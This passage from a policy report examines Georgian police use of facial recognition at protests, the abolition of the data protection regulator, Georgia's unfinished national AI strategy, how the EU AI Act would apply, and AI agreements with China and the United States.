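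But the same people describe other pressures. Tamuna mentions the ban on face coverings, and Nino says far fewer people came after the government seized the funds that paid protesters' fines. A civil servant with three young children stopped attending after learning about the cameras and the new criminal penalties. Erekle, a teacher who now rarely attends, describes retreating from the road to the pavement, and then further back, as protesting in each place became illegal.

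The cameras made punishment more likely, and the new laws made it more severe. The cameras would have frightened fewer people if the fine had been GEL 500 instead of GEL 5,000, and the higher fine would have mattered less if police had to stop each protester in person. Exhaustion after months of nightly protests may also have reduced turnout. Researchers would need regular crowd counts to compare with the dates of the new cameras, fines and arrests to separate these causes. The interviews show that surveillance kept some people away, but not that it caused most of the decline.

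Some protesters were not deterred. A news anchor jailed for six days in October 2025 told Eurasia Daily Monitor that people came out of detention more motivated. The news site Caucasian Knot reported demonstrations in Tbilisi and Batumi in September 2026, on the 652nd consecutive day of protests.

### Whether the identifications are lawful

The legal dispute arises because the article on biometric data in the 2023 data protection law does not mention administrative offences such as blocking a road. IDFI concluded that the police therefore had no right to use facial recognition in these cases.

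However, the Social Justice Center, a human rights group in Tbilisi, believes that Parliament formally filled the legal gap when it amended the Code of Administrative Offences on 6 February 2025. The amendment allows photographs, fingerprints, voice recordings and "other measures" to be used to identify an offender. The center suspects that the ministry had previously relied on a broad reading of "security purposes". The amendment would not clearly cover identifications made before it took effect.

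The center's main objection is that the law requires any use of personal data to be necessary and proportionate, as well as to have a legal basis. Police at a protest could instead check identity documents and issue fines on the spot. That would be difficult in a crowd of thousands and might lead to clashes, which is the best practical argument for using cameras. But Gnomon Wise found that patrol officers often managed the crowd's movement onto the road, gave no warning and then left. If the police do not first try to clear the road, they will struggle to argue that facial recognition was necessary.

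The amendment also concerns people who have committed an offence. IDFI found that operators zoomed in on people who stayed on the pavement, even before protesting there became an offence, and kept doing so after traffic had resumed.

The closest precedent is *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2023. Russian police found images on Telegram of Nikolay Glukhin's one-man protest. They used facial recognition to identify him and later to locate and detain him. The court held that this violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. His protest was peaceful and posed no danger to the public, so such an intrusive technology was not "necessary in a democratic society".

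Glukhin could not prove directly that the police had used facial recognition. The court accepted that they had, partly because they had found him so quickly and the Russian government offered no other explanation. This could help Georgian protesters, whose case files mention only a "special electronic program".

Georgia's use of facial recognition would probably fail the test in *Glukhin* too. The judgment does not rule out the technology in serious criminal cases, but a peaceful roadblock is much closer to Glukhin's protest than to a serious crime. The Georgian government could point out that a solo protest does not stop traffic, whereas repeatedly closing a main road affects many people. The Interior Ministry told AFP that it fined people only when there were too few demonstrators to justify blocking the road and the rally could take place without disrupting traffic. These points support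 the fines, but they do not explain why the police needed biometric data to impose them.

Georgian judges have generally accepted the images, and according to GYLA they do not usually assess whether an identification was legal or whether the officer had proper access to the database. Gnomon Wise found that courts routinely dismiss defendants' objections to the surveillance as outside the scope of the case.

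### The regulator's unfinished inquiry

GYLA asked the Personal Data Protection Service on 10 February 2025 to inspect the ministry's use of the cameras. Eight days later the Service opened two inspections, one of biometric data processing by 112 and the other of the ministry's special program. In March it said it could not give an assessment until the inspections were complete.

The Service appears to have published no findings before it closed a year later. The Democracy Research Institute wrote in July 2026 that the Service had never responded substantively to GYLA's request.

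Between February and mid-March 2025, IDFI helped eight people ask the Service to check how the ministry and 112 had handled their data. The Service did not review any of the complaints because the complainants' protest cases were still before the courts. All eight people challenged this decision. IDFI argued that a court deciding whether someone blocked a road was not examining whether the police had processed that person's data lawfully.

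Since the courts would not consider the surveillance either, protesters had nowhere to turn.

### The end of the Personal Data Protection Service

On 17 November 2025 the Speaker of Parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, announced that the State Audit Office would take over the work of the Personal Data Protection Service. Parliament approved the change on 17 December by 78 votes to one, according to the Parliament of Georgia's *The Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Personal Data Protection Service to be annulled* (2025). The Service closed on 2 March 2026.

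Papuashvili said that the wider reorganisation, which also moved the business ombudsman into the Economy Ministry, would save about GEL 20 million, according to Civil.ge's *Anti-Corruption Bureau to Be Abolished in 2026*. He did not say how much of the saving would come from closing the data protection regulator. He also argued that the Audit Office, as a constitutional body, had "a significantly higher degree of institutional independence", as quoted in 1TV's *SAO to assume functions of Personal Data Protection Service*.

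The argument about independence has some force. Parliament had abolished two data protection regulators by ordinary legislation in four years, and an institution established by the constitution would be harder to abolish. The Democracy Research Institute, a critic of the reform, acknowledges that observers had doubted the Service's independence from the start.

The institute replies that the Audit Office's job is to examine public spending, not to investigate surveillance or decide individual complaints. It also argues that abolishing the Service warned any successor of the consequences of acting independently. This second argument is less convincing because the Service had not ruled against the ministry over the cameras at the protests. Losing a specialist regulator is the more serious problem, because whoever investigates Polyface will need to understand access logs, matching thresholds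 and biometric databases.

On 1 July 2026, four months after the transfer, Mdinaradze announced plans to extend facial recognition cameras across the country for crime prevention and public security. The government presented the plan as part of a major upgrade to national security infrastructure, according to Georgia Today's *Georgia Plans Nationwide Facial Recognition Network and New Anti-Drone Defenses* (2026). Monitoring on this scale would require an impact assessment under the 2023 law. In February 2025, GYLA had asked whether the ministry had carried out an assessment for the cameras it already used, and the ministry appears not to have answered publicly.

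## The national AI strategy, the AI Act and new foreign partners, 2023 to 2026

When the government announced the nationwide camera network in July 2026, Georgia still had no national AI strategy. Such a strategy sets out what a government wants from AI, which bodies are responsible and how it will pay for the work. Unlike a law, it usually doesn't give citizens rights or companies duties. Efforts to write one for Georgia went back to at least 2023.

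### From a university draft to a minister's promise

An early draft of the strategy, *Guiding Principles of the National Strategy of Georgia on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came from the Business and Technology University, a private university in Tbilisi. It proposed seven priority sectors: education, justice, foreign and security policy, farming, healthcare, public finance and tourism. It also called for safeguards so that AI forecasts would not weaken the accountability of public institutions. The draft took its ethical principles from an expert group set up by the European Commission and paid special attention to EU documents, because full EU integration was an aim of Georgian foreign policy.

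The government does not appear to have adopted the draft. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (June 2024) still gave the lack of a national AI policy document as the main reason for the country's low score on AI governance. IDFI identified only one government document specifically on AI, an order by the president of the National Bank on managing the risks of statistical, AI and machine-learning models. The order covers only banking and finance.

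In 2024 Deputy Economy Minister Irakli Nadareishvili announced plans for an AI laboratory at Georgia's Innovation and Technology Agency (GITA), Agenda.ge reported. GITA is a state body founded in 2014 that funds and supports technology companies. The laboratory would look for practical uses of AI, especially in education, healthcare and farming, and develop AI in the Georgian language. Nadareishvili also spoke of creating a legal framework to help the industry grow and attract foreign investment.

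By late 2026 there was no public sign that the laboratory had opened or that the ministry had proposed such a framework. GITA does not appear to have published a separate budget for AI either. Its documented work is more general. In spring 2025 it began setting up an acceleration programme for start-ups, according to the European Commission's *Georgia 2025 Report* (2025).

The government did adopt a broader strategy for the digital economy and information society in February 2025. It runs to 2030 and has an action plan for the first three years.

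On 18 July 2026 Economy Minister Mariam Kvrivishvili told a meeting in Shanghai that Georgia was "currently working on a national artificial intelligence strategy", as quoted in Imedi's *Georgian Economy Minister* (2026). She also said the government was establishing the country's first AI research centre at a technology hub in Kutaisi, in western Georgia, where researchers, start-ups and international companies would develop products together.

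The hub was still in preparation when the Commission published its report in November 2025. The centre might not be Georgia's first, because a mathematics institute in Tbilisi already had an AI laboratory and a permanent AI department. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a draft of the strategy or an opening date for the centre.

### The UNESCO readiness assessment

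The ministry could draw on an EU-funded assessment. UNESCO hired PMCG, a Tbilisi consultancy, to examine whether Georgia was ready to use AI ethically, using UNESCO's standard method. The contract ran from September 2025 to February 2026, and the results were meant to inform the country's first AI strategy, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Country Report for Georgia and Ukraine*.

The method covers law, technical infrastructure, the economy and science, education, and social and cultural conditions. PMCG planned workshops in Tbilisi, Batumi, Kutaisi and Telavi. It also used "backcasting", which means agreeing on a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

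At the opening event on 26 September 2025, Nino Samvelidze of the EU Delegation contrasted Georgia's situation with the EU's "clear legal framework on AI", as quoted in PMCG's *Assessment of AI Readiness in Georgia* (2025). Government institutions attended, but PMCG describes the steering committee as made up of universities, civil society and private companies, and does not mention a ministry.

Luka Begiashvili, who wrote the assessment report, presented its main findings at a forum in Tbilisi on 17 April 2026. The country report is on UNESCO's website. PMCG's *Advancing Ethical AI Readiness in Georgia*, an account of the forum, gives no individual findings, only general themes such as collaboration, sharing knowledge and building capacity gradually. It names speakers from the EU, UNESCO, two large Georgian banks, technology companies and universities, but none from the Georgian government.

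Only the government can turn the recommendations into policy. Three months after the forum, Kvrivishvili confirmed that work on a strategy was under way, but she did not mention the assessment in the remarks Imedi reported. Without a draft, it is impossible to tell how much of the assessment the ministry will use.

### What the readiness scores measure

Georgia came 84th of 195 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, compiled by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Shiraliyeva (2026), in *Oxford Insights determines Georgia's AI readiness level*, listed the country's six scores:

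| Area | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Governance | 74.17 |
| AI infrastructure | 48.01 |
| Public sector adoption | 47.44 |
| Resilience | 36.55 |
| Development and diffusion | 29.19 |
| Policy capacity | 19.00 |

Policy capacity mainly measures whether a government has a plan for AI and has committed to carrying it out, so a low score is to be expected for a country without a strategy. Governance covers general rules and principles that also affect AI, such as data protection law and international commitments. Georgia has a data protection law modelled on the EU's, has signed the Council of Europe treaty and has endorsed UNESCO's principles on AI ethics, which probably explains how it could score 74 without an AI law.

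A score of this kind is weak evidence of how the police handle a protester's photograph. It also predates March 2026, when the government closed the specialist data protection regulator.

Georgia scored only 11.03 out of 100 for governance in the responsible AI index that IDFI described in 2024. The two results are compatible because the index covered rules and government action specifically on AI, and its evidence ended in November 2023. Georgia's overall score was 17.83, which ranked it 60th of 138 countries.

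Georgia ranked 99th of 193 countries in the 2023 Oxford Insights index, behind all its neighbours, according to IDFI's *Georgia's AI Readiness Index Results*. Its later rise of 15 places may partly reflect a change in method, because the 2023 edition grouped its indicators into three areas and the newer one groups them into six.

### The EU's AI Act and Georgian companies

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose:

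| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images online | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Software that scores borrowers, ranks job applicants or marks exams | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
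| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No special duties | None |

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. The main high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the later dates.

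A country that joins the EU must apply all EU legislation, apart from any temporary exceptions it negotiates. The AI Act is a regulation, so it would apply directly in Georgia from the day the country joined, but it is not Georgian law until then. The EU expects candidates to prepare before they join, because they need authorities that can inspect AI systems and companies that can document them. Georgia's Association Agreement with the EU dates from 2014, ten years before the Act.

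The Act can still apply to a company in Georgia. Suppose a start-up in Tbilisi sells an employer in Poland software that ranks job applicants. From December 2027 the start-up will have to manage and document the software's risks, design the software so that people can oversee it, and appoint a representative in the EU. These duties would apply even if the start-up kept the software on a server in Tbilisi and sent only the rankings to Poland, because the Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU.

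If the start-up breaks the high-risk rules, it could be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If it sells the same program only to Georgian employers, the Act does not apply. It would then be subject to the 2023 data protection law, whose fines are far smaller.

### How the Act would treat the cameras in Tbilisi

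The Act has its strictest police rules for live facial recognition, in which software identifies people in a public place as they are being filmed or after a short delay. Police may use it only to:

- search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
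- find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

Blocking a road fits none of these exceptions. If operators in Tbilisi search the face database while they film protesters, as AlgorithmWatch believes, they are doing something the Act has prohibited in the EU since February 2025.

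The evidence from Tbilisi is stronger for later identification from recordings. The Act classes this as high risk but does not ban it. Police may search recorded footage for someone only if there is a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and the search must be targeted. They generally need approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours. They may not make a decision that harms someone based only on a match.

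Most of the protest fines in Georgia were for administrative offences, not crimes. On a plain reading, the Act would not allow police to identify people from recordings in order to fine them for such offences. However, in October 2025 Georgia made certain repeat protest offences punishable by prison, so the Act could allow identification in those cases. A government could therefore widen the permitted use of facial recognition by turning minor offences into crimes, although courts could still find the use disproportionate. The Act also waives approval for the first identification of an unknown suspect if verifiable facts link that person to the crime.

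The Act would not ban the emotion-recognition function advertised for some of the cameras near Parliament. It prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats most other uses as high risk. Like the Council of Europe treaty, it excludes national security.

Adopting the Act would prohibit live searches for people who block roads, and probably most of the identifications that led to fines, but it would not end facial recognition at Georgian protests. The rules on recorded footage belong to the high-risk tier, so even police in the EU do not have to follow them until December 2027.

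### What the Commission's yearly reports say

The Commission's 2025 report deals with AI in two sentences. It notes that Georgia signed the Council of Europe treaty and says the country needs to align with the AI Act and create the necessary governance structures. The same chapter mentions the digital economy strategy and advises Georgia to follow EU security guidance on 5G networks to avoid depending on high-risk suppliers.

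Because the accession process had halted, the Commission limited its recommendations to what it calls the fundamentals, such as democracy and the courts. The sentence on the AI Act was therefore not a formal recommendation.

The 2026 report appeared on 4 November and covers the year to 1 September 2026. In an accompanying document, the Commission again called Georgia a candidate "in name only", according to The Messenger's *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026). The news site JAMnews reported that the Commission issued no new recommendations on accession negotiations. Press coverage focused on democracy and fundamental rights, not digital law. GYLA highlighted the report's findings on protest, including "the gradual entrenchment of restrictive policing practices", quoted in The Messenger's *GYLA Says EU Report Confirms Third Consecutive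 Year of Rights Deterioration* (2026).

The Foreign Ministry objected that the Commission could not properly assess Georgia's progress. The Messenger's *Foreign Ministry Says European Commission Report Fuels 'Anti-Georgian' Narratives* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that no meetings under the Association Agreement had taken place during the year because the EU had suspended dialogue. The objection is fair for technical subjects such as AI, where officials would normally go through the rules together. But the text of the AI Act is public, and Georgia's Parliament could adopt similar rules without a meeting in Brussels.

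### Which foreign support stopped and which continued

Prime Minister Kobakhidze put off accession talks in November 2024 and also rejected EU financial support until 2028. The EU withheld aid that directly benefits the Georgian authorities. Since October 2024, the EU has contracted 24 million euros for civil society and independent media, according to The Messenger's *EU Report Says Georgia Saw Severe Human Rights Restrictions in 2025* (2026).

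American support declined for two reasons. In July 2024 the Biden administration paused more than 95 million dollars in aid to the Georgian government over its anti-democratic actions. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US aid agency, USAID, worldwide. Nadareishvili had announced GITA's AI laboratory at a USAID programme event, but there is no evidence that USAID was going to pay for it, so the end of American aid may not explain why the laboratory has not appeared.

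The EU continued to fund AI research in Georgia. The country has been associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, since 2021, so Georgian institutes can compete for its grants. The EU-funded GAIN project brought together the Muskhelishvili Institute of Computational Mathematics in Tbilisi and the research centres DFKI in Germany and Inria in France. It trained 27 Georgian researchers and equipped the institute with a high-performance server, according to EU4Georgia's *EU-Georgia collaboration is a win-win for AI research and innovation* (2026). Participants in a pilot project produced four datasets, five open-access programs and two AI models.

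The institute also developed tools for detecting neurodegenerative diseases early and helped a local start-up build several language models for Georgian. Health and the Georgian language were two of the subjects Nadareishvili had planned for GITA's laboratory.

The Muskhelishvili Institute coordinates another EU-funded project, FORGE-AI, which has 13 members from Georgia, Armenia, Germany and France. Tbilisi State University, a member, lists GITA among the others. The EU's refusal to fund the Georgian authorities has therefore not kept GITA, a state agency, out of EU-funded research projects.

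### Agreements with China and the United States

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2026, Kvrivishvili announced a joint working group on AI with China. *Georgia, China establish joint AI working group* (Prangishvili, 2026) reports that her ministry had signed a memorandum with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top state planning agency. The Russian state outlet Sputnik Georgia reported that the two countries will develop AI technologies together. Neither account mentions a budget, a specific project or a deadline.

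Nadareishvili, who had announced the GITA laboratory at the American-funded event two years earlier, was also in the delegation. According to the news site Geotimes, he called the conference an opportunity for Georgia to join the global discussion on the development, responsible governance and safety of AI.

About ten weeks later, Georgia's ambassador in Washington, Tamar Taliashvili, signed a US-initiated declaration on an AI "partnership of opportunities", according to an embassy statement carried by Sputnik Georgia on 30 September. The declaration aims to strengthen international cooperation, develop infrastructure and support innovation. Sputnik Georgia's report mentions no money or binding duties.

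The government says it works with all sides because a small country cannot develop AI by itself. "No country can realize the full potential of artificial intelligence on its own," Kvrivishvili said in Shanghai, where she also presented Georgia as a digital gateway between Europe and Asia. In Geneva that month, President Kavelashvili said AI tends to concentrate power because it needs so much money, computing power and data. He said this must not lead to "digital tyranny" or erode national sovereignty, Georgia Today reported.

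The European Commission sees the government's wider course differently. In its 2025 report, the Commission wrote that the refusal to open accession talks "unequivocally confirmed" a shift away from earlier governments' policies and from most Georgians' European aspirations. It was not referring to the AI agreements, which came later and appear to have attracted little public criticism.

The memorandum with China is weak evidence of a turn away from Europe after 2024, because it commits Georgia to little and the declaration with the United States followed so soon. The Chinese cameras and Russian face-matching software that the Interior Ministry bought are stronger evidence. But they do not show a simple turn either, since the ministry's contracts with the Russian supplier began in 2013, the year before Georgia signed its Association Agreement with the EU.
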